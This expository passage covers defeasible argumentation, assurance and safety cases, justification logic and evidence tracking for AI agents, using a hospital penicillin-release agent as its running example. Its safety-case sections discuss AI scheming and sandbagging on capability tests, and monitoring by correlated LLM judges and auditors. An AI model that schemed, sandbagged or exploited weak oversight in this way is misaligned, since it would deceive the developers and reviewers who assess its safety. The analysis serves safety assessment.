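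An agent that records only "confidence reduced" would lose the distinction between undercutting and rebuttal, which affects what to do next. If the test was undercut, the obvious next step is to repeat it once the drug has cleared. If its result was rebutted, the agent has two credible pieces of evidence that disagree, and there may be nothing wrong with either.

### Working out which arguments stand

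When arguments defeat other arguments, we need a rule for which ones survive. A natural rule is that an argument survives exactly when no surviving argument defeats it. This works for the swans. Nobody challenges Simon, so his argument survives, Herbert's fails, and your original argument survives after all.

In 1995, Phan Minh Dung published a general treatment that ignores everything about arguments except which of them attack which. An *abstract argumentation framework* is a pair (Args, Att), where Args is a set of arguments and Att is a set of ordered pairs of them. If (X, Y) is in Att, then X attacks Y. The other definitions are:

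- A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks a member.
- A set *defends* an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker.
- A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set.
- The *grounded extension* is the smallest set that contains exactly the arguments it defends.

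*Preferred extensions as stable models* (2008) describes an admissible set as a coherent point of view. There can be several preferred extensions, but there is always exactly one grounded extension. If F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends, we can find the grounded extension by starting from the empty set and applying F repeatedly until nothing changes.

The hospital case provides a chain of three arguments:

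- A: The skin test was negative, so the patient is not allergic.
- B: She was taking antihistamines, so the test shows nothing.
- C: The pharmacy record shows that she stopped in time, so the drug did not affect the test.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. The computation takes three steps:

1. F(∅) = {C}. The empty set attacks nothing, so it defends only arguments that have no attackers, and C is the only one.
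2. F({C}) = {A, C}. B is the only attacker of A, and C attacks B.
3. F({A, C}) = {A, C}. Nothing has changed, so this is the grounded extension.

The agent can therefore accept that the patient is not allergic. The admissible sets are ∅, {C} and {A, C}, so {A, C} is also the only preferred extension. The set {A} is not admissible because B attacks A and A does not attack B. If the pharmacy record did not exist, the grounded extension would be {B}, and the agent would have to stop relying on the test.

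If we leave out the antihistamines and suppose instead that the record contains the note of an earlier reaction, we get an argument N that she is allergic because she reacted severely before. A and N have contradictory conclusions, so each attacks the other. Since both are attacked, F(∅) = ∅ and the grounded extension is empty. But each also defends itself by attacking the other, so there are two preferred extensions: {A}, which supports the conclusion that she is not allergic, and {N}, which supports the conclusion that she is.

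Pollock discusses an example with the same structure. Two reliable people come into a windowless room. Jones says that it is raining outside, and Smith says that it is not. Pollock thinks you should believe neither. This is an exception to the natural rule above, because each argument fails even though no surviving argument defeats it. He calls this *collective defeat*. *Supplement to Defeasible Reasoning* (Koons 2021) summarises his general solution, which is to consider every permissible way of labelling the arguments "defeated" or "undefeated". A conclusion is warranted only if it is undefeated under all of them.

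Pollock also uses collective defeat to answer the lottery paradox. Since one ticket must win, combining the arguments that each of the other tickets will lose gives an argument that ticket 1 will win. This rebuts the argument that ticket 1 will lose. The same is true of every ticket, so all the arguments fail. You may conclude that a ticket is very unlikely to win, but not that it will lose.

This solution depends on knowing that one ticket will win. If the agent releases penicillin to 100 patients after negative tests, nobody knows that any of them is allergic, so the 100 arguments don't conflict and none is defeated. An agent that combined their conclusions would accept that none of the patients is allergic, although at least one of them probably is. Collective defeat removes the contradiction in the lottery, but it doesn't account for how small risks accumulate.

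### Building arguments from rules

Dung's framework also does not specify where the attacks come from. In the chain above, C attacked B and not the reverse only because the example was set up that way. Sanjay Modgil and Henry Prakken's ASPIC+ framework constructs the arguments and derives the attacks.

An ASPIC+ argument is a tree that starts from premises and applies rules to them. *Strict* rules have no exceptions, while *defeasible* rules hold only in general. One argument can *undermine* another's uncertain premise, *rebut* a conclusion drawn by a defeasible rule, or *undercut* a defeasible rule by showing that it does not apply in this case. Arguments are also ranked by preference, usually based on how reliable their rules and premises are. A rebutting or undermining attack fails if the attacking argument is weaker than its target, but an undercutting attack succeeds regardless of preference.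 The successful attacks then form a Dung framework, which is evaluated as before.

This exposes an assumption in the hospital example, that the pharmacy record is more reliable than the medication list. B depends on an intermediate conclusion, "she was taking antihistamines on the day of the test", which the agent drew from the list. C depends on the pharmacy record, which implies that she was not. These conclusions contradict each other, so B and C attack each other. Without a preference between them, the grounded extension is empty and the agent may not rely on the test. If the agent prefers a dated pharmacy record to a list that nobody has updated for months, C defeats B and A is accepted again. The pharmacy record therefore restores the support only in combination with this preference, which ASPIC+ requires to be stated explicitly.

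Preferences can resolve the conflict between the skin test and the note in the same way. If the hospital ranks recorded severe reactions above skin tests, N defeats A and the patient counts as allergic. However, a ranking is much cruder than a likelihood ratio. Weights of evidence add up, so several mediocre tests can outweigh one good one. In ASPIC+, this is possible only if somebody writes a rule for combining the tests.

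### Actions as conclusions

The conclusion of an argument can also be an action. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, apply this to a robot that helps an elderly person. It scores each possible action by how far it satisfies or violates seven duties, from +2 to −2. In one situation, the patient has refused her medication after a reminder. Four actions satisfy at least one duty, and their scores differ on four of the duties:

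| Action | Stay ready | Minimise harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn her that the robot will notify an overseer | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer now | 0 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Return to its waiting position | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Charge its battery | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The robot compares these scores using a principle that a learning program extracted from ethicists' verdicts on pairs of actions. Each clause of the principle lists the minimum differences in score that make one action preferable to another. One clause favours an action that is at least one point better at minimising harm, provided that it isn't too much worse on certain other duties. This clause ranks warning above both charging and waiting. Another clause ranks warning above notifying, because the only difference between them is that warning respects her autonomy more.

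Liao and colleagues use two types of argument. The first type supports an action, as in "the ethical consequences of warning are acceptable, so the system should warn." The second type attacks a rival, as in "the consequences of warning are acceptable, and a clause ranks warning above charging, so the consequences of charging are not acceptable." There are ten arguments, and none attacks the argument for warning. The framework's only extension contains the argument for warning and the three arguments that use it against its rivals.

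Liao and colleagues call an argument *sceptically justified* if it belongs to every extension, and *credulously justified* if it belongs to at least one but not all. An action has the same status as the argument for it. Warning is sceptically justified. If two actions had each been preferable to the other on different clauses, they would have attacked each other and both could have been credulously justified. Liao and colleagues also prove that an action's status always matches the robot's ranking, so an action that alone ranks first is sceptically justified, and actions that tie for first are credulously justified.

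Suppose the hospital's agent has an argument for releasing the penicillin, based on the skin test, and an argument for holding it, based on the note. With no preference between the two, each action is credulously justified. If that were enough, the agent could release penicillin to a patient with a recorded severe reaction and cite a coherent set of arguments for doing so. Requiring sceptical justification for a release would be much safer. But holding the order isn't sceptically justified either, and the agent has to do one or the other, so the hospital needs to choose a default in advance.

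The robot can apply the same method to its own sensors. If they report both that the battery is low and that it is fully charged, the report of a full charge counts only on the assumption that the battery is working normally. A further report that the battery is abnormal defeats this assumption, so the robot concludes that the battery is low.

"Justified" in this system means that the argument stands, given the scores and the principle, whether or not the scores are right. The robot gets the scores from a decision tree that the project's ethicist trained with examples, and the framework contains no argument that warning deserves −1 for autonomy rather than −2. The mathematical result shows that the arguments reproduce the robot's ranking, which they would do even if the ranking were bad. The scores and clauses also settle how conflicting duties trade off, which is itself a hard question.

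### Arguments for a whole system

Engineers use an *assurance case* to show that a system is fit for use. It makes a claim about the system and backs it with a structured argument based on evidence. An assurance case about safety is called a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. It stresses that a safety case concerns a given application in a given operating environment, so it can't show that a system is safe in every setting.

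In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose a stricter method for building assurance cases. The top claim rests on subclaims, which rest on further subclaims and finally on evidence. Each step should be deductive where possible, so that true subclaims guarantee the claim above them. This often requires a "side claim", for example that a list of hazards is complete. The advantage of deductive steps is that any doubt must be about a particular claim or item of evidence.

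One of their examples is a case that uses random testing to show that a system is reliable. The first draft relies on the claim that the system "passed N tests". But almost any system will eventually pass N tests if you ignore the failures along the way, so the claim is revised to "N successive failure-free demands and no other failures". Somebody then asks about the *oracle*, the means of judging whether each test came out right. The developers had validated it against the previous version of the system, and the requirements have changed since then. The oracle may be just as likely to have performed well on the old version whether or not it is sound for the new one, in which case that performance is not evidence that it is sound for the new one.

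To measure this, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a formula by Kemeny and Oppenheim:

(P(E | C) − P(E | not C)) / (P(E | C) + P(E | not C))

This measure is zero for the oracle. For the skin test, it is 0.65 for a negative result as evidence of "not allergic" and 0.88 for a positive result as evidence of "allergic". It therefore ranks the two results in the same order as the likelihood ratio. Bloomfield and Rushby don't generally recommend putting numbers on such judgements, but they think it helps to ask how probable the evidence would be if the claim were false.

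An Assurance 2.0 case has to meet the *Indefeasibility Criterion*. Its authors must have dealt with every doubt they have identified, and no credible doubt that would change the conclusion may remain. They must therefore search thoroughly for defeaters. A separate team can help by writing a *countercase*, which argues that the top claim is false and needs only one strong defeater to succeed. When somebody finds a defeater, the authors must show that it fails, change the system or the case to remove the problem, or consciously accept it as a residual doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this to the claim that incident monitoring will detect all novel cyberattacks within a day, which had an open defeater. If such a doubt is significant and nobody can remove or mitigate it, the case has failed to establish its top claim.

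A claim can meet the criterion and still be uncertain. If the steps are deductive and the subclaims are independent, confidence in the top claim is the product of the confidence in each subclaim, so it falls as the case gains subclaims. Unlike a plain argumentation framework, Assurance 2.0 accounts for this accumulating risk, but in a separate calculation.

Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, have taken up safety cases since 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute has made them a research programme. Google DeepMind published a case for an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which claims that the model can't cause severe harm by *scheming*, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The argument has two branches:

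1. To cause severe harm in this way, a model would need both the stealth of a top human and basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

Even a perfect case for deploying a system would not justify each of its actions. Suppose the hospital claims in its safety case that no more than 3% of the patients who receive penicillin from the agent are allergic to it. If the agent releases orders only after negative tests, 20 in 875 of these patients (2.3%) are allergic, so the claim is true. If the agent then ignores a note of an earlier severe reaction and releases an order, the claim can still be true, but that release is unjustified. An agent that nobody should have deployed may also take a justified action, such as releasing an order for a patient who safely took penicillin last month.

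The gap is even wider for frontier models. The DeepMind case concerns only severe harm, which its external reviewers took to mean something like 100 deaths or a billion dollars in losses from one incident. A model could make many bad decisions about individual patients and still cause far less harm than that.

### Attacks that nobody looked for

In Dung's framework, an argument that nothing attacks belongs to the grounded extension and, as *Graduality in Argumentation* (2011) reports, to every preferred extension. But an argument counts as unattacked whenever nobody has added an attack on it to the framework. Before anyone opens the medication list, A is the only argument about the patient, and it is accepted. It is rejected when somebody finds the antihistamines, and accepted again when somebody finds the pharmacy record. A has the same status at the end as at the beginning, when nobody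 had asked about antihistamines.

The absence of a record is sometimes good evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a flight database, in which not listing a flight at a certain time means that there isn't one. This works because people enter every flight. Similarly, the absence of an allergy note gives the agent evidence that the patient has no allergy only if staff reliably record reactions and records from other hospitals reach this one.

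A further problem with safety cases is that the people who write them usually want the argument to succeed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that tested DeepMind's case by trying to show that the system was *not* safe. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, with little contact with DeepMind.

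In its case, DeepMind assumed that people working under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and inferred that a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers found two clear counterexamples, neither of which required any stealth. In 2012, a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Both incidents were public knowledge before DeepMind published its case, so the assumption had stood only because nobody had checked it against them.

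The reviewers also found an undercutting defeater. The case does not prove that the model was not *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming on the tests. If it was, a poor result would not show that it lacked the ability. DeepMind had listed some defeaters itself, but it neither quantified the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. The reviewers could criticize the argument only because DeepMind had published it, and they praised the case as unusually explicit. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for a deployment decision or meant it only as research.

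Counting defeaters can mislead as a measure of how well a team searched for them. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes one such measure, the "Baconian probability", which gives the number of defeaters a team has resolved alongside the number it has identified. A team that thinks of three easy objections and answers them all can report 3 out of 3. A more diligent team might report 18 out of 20, which looks worse even though its case is probably better. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which presumably means objections that people raise because they are easy to dismiss. It recommends recording why the team included or dismissed each defeater, so that reviewers can check the reasoning. Researchers have also tried using language models to suggest defeaters, as in *CoDefeater* (2024).

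Feakins and colleagues think much work on frontier AI safety cases starts too late. Developers test a finished model, find no dangerous behaviour, and argue that it is safe to release. Aircraft, by contrast, are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not just because they did not crash in tests. Safety engineers call a case written only to confirm a decision "paper safety".

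A related worry is that nobody may understand the argument well enough to challenge it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that a good safety case used to be sufficient evidence that its writers understood the risks, but no longer is, because developers work under time pressure and AI can generate coherent documents. They propose requiring decision-makers to show that they can explain, challenge and revise the case, and to list what they do not understand and whether it matters. They tried the method on two scenarios and devised tests of understanding, but do not yet know whether the tests work.

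A different weakness of the probabilistic account is that it needs a prior. An argumentation framework lets the agent proceed without one, but the agent can then miss information that a prior would include. In the three groups of patients considered earlier, the probability of "not allergic" after the same negative test ranged from 0.826 to 0.998. Argument A is the same in all three groups, and it stands unless somebody thinks to add the attack "half of the patients in this group are allergic". A doubtful prior is easier to dispute than a missing attack, because the prior is a number that other people can see.

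A probability can also reflect a defeater before anyone has checked for it. Suppose that 1 in 10 of the patients who test negative had taken antihistamines, that the drug suppresses every reaction, and that allergic patients are no more likely than others to take it. The figure of 0.977 is then an average over two kinds of patient, because the probability of not being allergic is 0.90 for those who took the drug and 0.986 for those who did not. So when the pharmacy record shows that the patient did not take the drug, the support rises above its original level, since 0.977 already included the chance that she had. If the hospital measured the test's error rates on its ordinary patients, the figure would include that chance even if nobody there had ever thought about antihistamines.

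An unsuccessful search for a defeater is stronger evidence that none exists when the search was likely to find one. Using the same figures, if the agent's check of the records would find antihistamine use 9 times out of 10, finding no record of it reduces the chance that the patient took the drug from 10% to about 1%. If the check would find it only 2 times out of 10, the chance falls only to about 8%. An agent that reports "no defeaters found" should therefore also report how likely its search was to find one if it existed.

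Nobody has comparable figures for a new AI model. Barrett, Bloomfield and the other reviewers considered calculating likelihood ratios for DeepMind's tests but did not publish any, because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They used verbal grades instead. They rated the stealth tests as "moderate" support for the claim that the model does not robustly show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, and only "weak" support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in actual use.

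## Which evidence a claim rests on

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case published no likelihood ratios, partly because the tests overlapped. Overlapping tests provide less evidence than separate ones, but nobody can see the overlap in a record that contains only "claim supported by tests". The hospital's agent has the same problem if its log reads "not allergic: justified". If the hospital learns that a batch of skin tests was faulty, it must find every release that relied on the batch, but the log doesn't include the evidence for any of them.

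*Justification logic* includes the evidence for a claim in the formula that states it. Older logics of knowledge use □F for "the agent knows F", and define this as F being true in every situation compatible with what the agent knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justification Logic* (2011) observes that anyone asked how they know that Lincoln was tall would instead mention books and photographs. Justification logic therefore replaces □F with t:F, read as "t is a justification for F". Sergei Artemov introduced the first such system in 1995 to describe mathematical proofs, and Melvin Fitting later gave it the semantics that is now standard.

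In Fitting's semantics, t:F is true if F holds in every situation the agent considers possible and t is *admissible* evidence for F. Admissible evidence need not be conclusive. It is like testimony that a court agrees to hear and may still disbelieve. The logic doesn't analyse what makes evidence admissible, but it does specify how justifications combine:

- **Application:** s:(F → G) → (t:F → [s·t]:G). If s justifies "if F, then G" and t justifies F, then s and t used together justify G.
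- **Sum:** s:F → [s+t]:F, and t:F → [s+t]:F. Whatever one body of evidence justifies, a larger body that includes it also justifies.
- **Factivity:** t:F → F. If something justifies F, then F is true.

Let N be "the skin test was negative" and C be "this patient is not allergic". If the test report n justifies N, and the hospital's validation records r justify the rule N → C, then r·n justifies C by application. The expression r·n lists the evidence for C. If the report turns out to belong to another patient, the hospital can search for every claim whose justification contains n.

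Some systems of justification logic leave out factivity, the principle that a justified claim is true. Factivity suits mathematics, where nobody can prove a falsehood, but a logic for the hospital has to leave it out because 20 of the 875 patients with negative tests are allergic.

Letia and Groza (2013), in *Justificatory and Explanatory Argumentation for Committing Agents*, note that the sum principle makes justification monotonic, meaning that new evidence never defeats an existing justification. If the test report justifies "not allergic", the report together with a record of antihistamine use still justifies it. Justification logic therefore shows what a claim depends on, but the hospital also needs a theory of defeat to decide whether the evidence still supports the claim.

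### The red barn

Naming the evidence can resolve the red barn puzzle, which comes from Alvin Goldman and Saul Kripke. As in Locke's case of the driver among barn façades, I see a real barn but, on the usual view, don't know that it is a barn, because I could easily have been looking at a fake. In this version, the barn I see is red and none of the fakes are, so I do know that it is a *red* barn. But it seems absurd that I could know it is a red barn without knowing it is a barn.

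Let B be "it is a barn" and R be "it is red". In the older notation, □(B ∧ R) and □((B ∧ R) → B) are both cases of knowledge. Knowledge should carry over to whatever follows from them, but □B is not knowledge. Justification logic starts from three statements instead:

1. u:B. My general impression of a barn, u, is a reason to believe that it is a barn.
2. v:(B ∧ R). My view of a red barn, v, is a reason to believe that it is a red barn.
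3. a:((B ∧ R) → B). The logical truth that a red barn is a barn has its own justification, a.

Applying the third to the second gives [a·v]:B. I therefore have two justifications for the same belief, but only the one through v gives me knowledge. Knowledge carries over from "red barn" to "barn" only through v. The fact that u doesn't give me knowledge is not a counterexample, because I didn't derive u:B from anything I knew.

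The story about the fakes, not the logic, establishes that u is the worse reason. One could also add separate symbols for belief and knowledge to the older notation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Justification Logic* objects that this would label one case "belief" and the other "knowledge" without recording the difference in reasons that makes the labels correct.

Bertrand Russell gave a similar case in 1912. A man believes that the late Prime Minister's last name began with B because he thinks the late Prime Minister was Balfour. The belief is true, but the late Prime Minister was Campbell-Bannerman. Let B be the man's belief, w his wrong reason for it, and r the right one. If r:B holds and r is factive, then B is true. It follows trivially that w:B → B, so the wrong reason looks factive too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "induced factivity" and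 shows that it cannot be derived without assuming r:B.

This mistake is easy to make when auditing an agent. Suppose the hospital's admission form shows "no known allergies" for everyone because the software fills in the box by default. The entry is correct for 900 patients in 1,000 but worthless as evidence, because it is the same for the other 100. An auditor who judged the form by how often patients really had no allergy would score it at 90%. If the form is listed in the agent's log as the basis for a claim, somebody can at least ask where its entries come from.

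In the deontic version of the logic, the same notation t:A means that A is obligatory because of reason t. *Impossible and Conflicting Obligations in Justification Logic* (Faroldi, Ghari and colleagues, 2023) discusses someone who has promised Jones to meet him now and promised Smith not to meet Jones. Standard deontic logic treats "A is obligatory and not-A is obligatory" as a contradiction, although people often make incompatible promises. With reasons attached, the promises become s:A and t:¬A, and the logic rules out only a single reason that requires both A and its opposite. The logic must therefore drop the sum principle, which would merge s and t into one reason, s+t, that requires both and brings the contradiction back. In the hospital, a doctor's prescription may oblige the agent to release an order while an allergy protocol obliges it to hold the order. The agent can record both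 obligations consistently, but it needs some ranking of reasons to decide between them.

### When a second opinion is new evidence

Suppose the agent orders a second test because it wants more support than one negative result provides. The two tests are independent once we know whether the patient is allergic. About 812 of the 855 non-allergic patients who tested negative will test negative again, as will 4 of the 20 allergic patients who tested negative. A second negative result therefore raises the probability of "not allergic" from 0.977 to 812/816, or about 0.995.

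Now suppose that the agent instead asks a second AI model to check, and the model only rereads the first report. It replies that the test was negative and the patient is not allergic. To calculate what a second item of evidence E₂ adds to a first item E₁, we need its likelihood ratio *given* the first:

P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | not C and E₁)

A negative result from an independent test has a likelihood ratio of 4.75 in favor of no allergy. The second model's reply has a ratio of 1, because the model will reply "negative" to a negative report whether or not the patient is allergic. The probability that the patient is not allergic therefore stays at 0.977. An agent that counted the reply as another independent test would put the risk of an allergy at 1 in 204 instead of the correct 1 in 44.

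If the first model sometimes misreads reports, a second reading can still support a different claim, N, that the test was negative. It can't make the test any better at detecting allergies.

Many real cases are in between. Suppose the test misses some allergic patients for a reason that persists, such as a drug they take every day, so that an allergic patient who tested negative once has a 60% chance of testing negative again. If the second test is as reliable as before for everyone else, its likelihood ratio is now 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, and the probability rises only to 0.985.

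In justification logic, the two tests give r·n₁ and r·n₂, while both readings of the first report lead back to n₁. A repeated component is therefore a sign that the agent may be counting the same evidence twice. But its absence doesn't show that the evidence is independent, since n₁ and n₂ are different reports even if the same drug spoiled both tests. The sum n₁+n₂ justifies whatever either report justifies, but it doesn't represent how strongly, so it doesn't capture the increase from 0.977 to 0.995.

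### Semantic laundering

The second model's reply is especially likely to mislead if it reaches the agent through a tool. Most agents work in a loop in which a language model requests a tool call, the software runs the tool, and the result enters the model's context as an observation. The tool may be a database query or another language model with a name like "risk expert".

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that this design confuses how information arrived with why anyone should believe it. They define the *warrant* of a proposition P as a pair:

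warrant(P) = ⟨O, I⟩

For a proposition P, O is the set of observations that ground it, and I is the set of inference rules that derive P from those observations. A step increases P's warrant only if it adds a new observation or a new validated rule, meaning one whose correctness has been established externally. *Semantic laundering* occurs when a system treats a weakly warranted proposition as strongly warranted after it crosses a boundary such as a tool call, although the crossing added no new observation or validated rule. For example, a language model suggests "Pneumonia, prescribe amoxicillin" with a confidence of 0.65, and the system records this as an observation and then treats it as something it may assert without qualification.

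They sort tools into three classes:

| Class | What the tool does | May its output count as an observation? |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | Reports the state of the world, like a sensor or database query | Yes |
| Computation | Transforms observations by fixed rules, like sorting or filtering | Yes |
| Generator | Produces new propositions, like a language model | No |

Their main result is the "Theorem of Inevitable Self-Licensing", which makes three assumptions about the software. The outputs of agents and tools belong to one type of proposition, and the software treats them as interchangeable. It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever the class of the tool. Finally, it gives each proposition a status (assert it, assert it conditionally or refuse), and propositions generated by a language model may influence that status. The proof sketch then runs as follows:

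1. The agent, a language model, generates a proposition p₁.
2. It calls a tool that contains a second language model, which takes p₁ and returns p₂.
3. The software accepts p₂ as an observation.
4. It uses p₂ to decide the status of p₁.
5. Since p₁ and p₂ are of the same type and come from the same kind of process, the system's propositions are helping to license themselves.

Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that circular justification is inevitable in such a system, even with better models. They apply the same argument to "LLM-as-judge" schemes, in which one language model evaluates another's output.

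### How much the theorem proves

The proof shows that one model's output influences the status of another's. This is weaker than vicious circularity, in which a claim's support depends on the claim itself. A second doctor's opinion affects how far we trust the first doctor's, but we would call this circular only if the second doctor simply repeated the first. The second model might do that, since it receives p₁ as its input, but this depends on how the model behaves, which the proof does not address. The third assumption is also only that generated propositions *may* influence the status. The proof therefore shows that the design does nothing to prevent circular support, but not that circular support must occur.

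The rule that a generator never supplies an observation is also too strict if it means that a generator never supplies evidence. Suppose the hospital has a model that reads a patient's old medical notes and reports whether they suggest an allergy. Staff check it on patients who had a negative skin test and whose allergy status they later established. It reports "no sign of allergy" for 90% of those without the allergy and 40% of those with it. Given a negative skin test, that report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2.25 and raises the probability of "not allergic" from 0.977 to 0.990. Romanchuk and Bondar exclude "stochastic generation" from their validated rules, but the skin test is unreliable too, and the hospital trusts it only because it has records of how often the test is right. They also hold that even an ideal language model would produce propositions rather than observations.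 That classification may be correct, but the output of a model known never to be wrong would still be excellent evidence.

An observer, such as a database query, can return something that a generator, such as a language model, wrote. If a language model drafts a note saying "no allergy" and the software saves it to the patient's record, a later query will correctly report what the record contains. In that case, knowing where the entry came from is more informative than knowing which class of tool returned it.

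The worry about models checking models does have empirical support, because their errors are far from independent. For a panel of n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this for language models choosing the better of two responses. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured it for nine models judging how one sentence bears on another, using the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer.

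| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Ten judges from five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |

The three frontier models were each right 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. When Kohli's nine models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel's majority was right on 72% of all items, so unanimity was still evidence that an answer was right, though much weaker evidence than nine independent votes would have been.

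*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar pattern on multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

A second opinion from a different company's model is not necessarily more independent than one from the same company's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models, and among those that shared a developer or a base architecture. But when Hossain and colleagues compared frontier models, those from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. Pairing a frontier model with a small open one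 reduced the correlation to 0.07, but this did not guarantee a better verdict, because the small models were also much less accurate. On the same examples, a majority vote of six frontier and five small models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models from different providers.

These results suggest that an agent could give a model's output the weight that its measured errors justify, given the evidence the agent already has. Romanchuk and Bondar's sample code instead marks a generator's output as "weak" in every case, which is a sensible default where nobody has measured the errors. Either way, they are right to criticize software that marks everything from a tool as "strong". They are also right that an investigator who asks what a decision by such software was based on will be told only that "the expert tool recommended it".

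Romanchuk and Bondar limit the theorem to systems that satisfy its three assumptions. They think these assumptions describe the dominant design of current agent software, but they do not claim that every agent must license itself. They say the problem occurs only when generators are admitted as observers. They call the result architectural rather than empirical, and make no claims about the quality of any model or how far the argument applies to other fields. They leave the formal type system that would enforce the three classes to future work.

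### What a log entry can establish

Keeping track of evidence requires records, and records can also seem to prove more than they do. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, proposes attaching six pieces of information to any claim that somebody makes on the basis of an agent's logs. The main example is a record, numbered ae-0042, of a human analyst approving an action by an agent:

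| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| Event | The approval |
| Property, or what the record is evidence of | That somebody recorded an approval |
| Mechanism | A signature, a reference to the previous record, and a published fingerprint of the record |
| Assumptions | The approver's key is valid, logging was working, and the approver's role and the policy then in force are available |
| Limitation | Does not establish that the approval was authorised, wise or legally sufficient |
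| Threat scope | Somebody later denying the approval or altering the record |

The fingerprint is a *hash*, a short code calculated from the approval record that will almost certainly change if anyone edits the record. Publishing the hash outside the organisation, for example through a time-stamping service, shows that the record existed by the date of publication. Anyone can then check that the record has not changed since. They can't tell from the hash whether the analyst understood what the agent was about to do, or whether approving it was right.

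The same applies to the hospital. A signed and hashed test report lets a reviewer confirm that the agent's copy matches the original, but if a nurse wrote down the wrong result, the hash preserves the mistake. In the terms used above, the hash protects n but does not make it a better reason to believe that the patient is not allergic.

A log can also be accurate but incomplete. Brömme suggests measuring coverage as C = M/N, where N is the number of records that should exist and M is the number of those that do. Suppose the hospital requires three records for each release: the test report, a check of the patient's medication, and the release itself. For 100 releases, N is 300, and if 285 of these records exist, C is 0.95. N has to come from the hospital's policy and an independent count of releases. If it came from the log, a missing record would be left out of both M and N, and C would always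 be 1. Even when C is correctly measured as 1, events that nobody expected may have gone unrecorded.

Brömme presents this as a conceptual proposal and has not tested it on a working system. Unlike argumentation frameworks, the proposal does not yet have rules for combining claims or handling conflicts between them.

The proposal leaves one problem open. An AI agent may audit the logs, but its finding is another claim that somebody must check. Some justification logics have a notation for this: if t justifies F, then !t justifies the claim that t justifies F, !!t justifies the claim that !t justifies this, and so on without end. Brömme recommends giving the auditing agent separate keys and a separate path for collecting records, and having people regularly compare samples of its findings with the original records. Separate keys make it harder for one compromised component to corrupt both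 the log and the audit, but they don't make the auditor's errors independent of the audited agent's. If the two run on similar models, the auditor may well approve the agent's mistakes.

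## How much support an action needs

The hospital's agent must still either release the penicillin or hold it, however carefully it records its evidence. After one negative skin test, the claim "this patient is not allergic" has a probability of 0.977. Whether that is enough to release the drug depends on how bad it would be to give it to an allergic patient.

Suppose that releasing the order gains B if the claim is true and loses L if it is false, in both cases compared with holding the order. If p is the probability of the claim, the *expected value* of releasing is the average of the two results, weighted by their probabilities:

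p × B − (1 − p) × L

Holding the order scores 0 on this scale, so releasing it is better if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × L. Rearranging gives a threshold for p:

p > L/(L + B)

Here are the thresholds for four invented orders, and what the agent should do at each stage of testing:

| B | L | Threshold | No test (0.900) | One negative test (0.977) | Two negative tests (0.995) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
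| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | Release | Release | Release |
| 1 | 20 | 0.952 | Hold | Release | Release |
| 1 | 100 | 0.990 | Hold | Hold | Release |
| 10 | 100 | 0.909 | Hold | Release | Release |

Releasing the order after one negative test has an expected value of 0.52 if the loss is 20, and −1.31 if the loss is 100. With the larger loss, the agent must hold the order until a second, independent test comes back negative. If the same drug could have spoiled both tests, as in the earlier example where the probability rose only to 0.985, two negative results are not enough. In the last row, the reaction is just as severe, but one test is enough because the patient needs the penicillin ten times as much.

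The rule is easier to apply using odds. The agent should release the drug if the odds of the claim are greater than L/B. One negative test gives odds of 42.75 to 1, which is enough for any drug that harms an allergic patient less than 42.75 times as much as it helps a patient who isn't allergic. The agent therefore doesn't need precise values for B and L unless L/B is close to 43. However, B and L must account for everything that matters, and they may not be able to account for some duties.

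### When to look for more evidence

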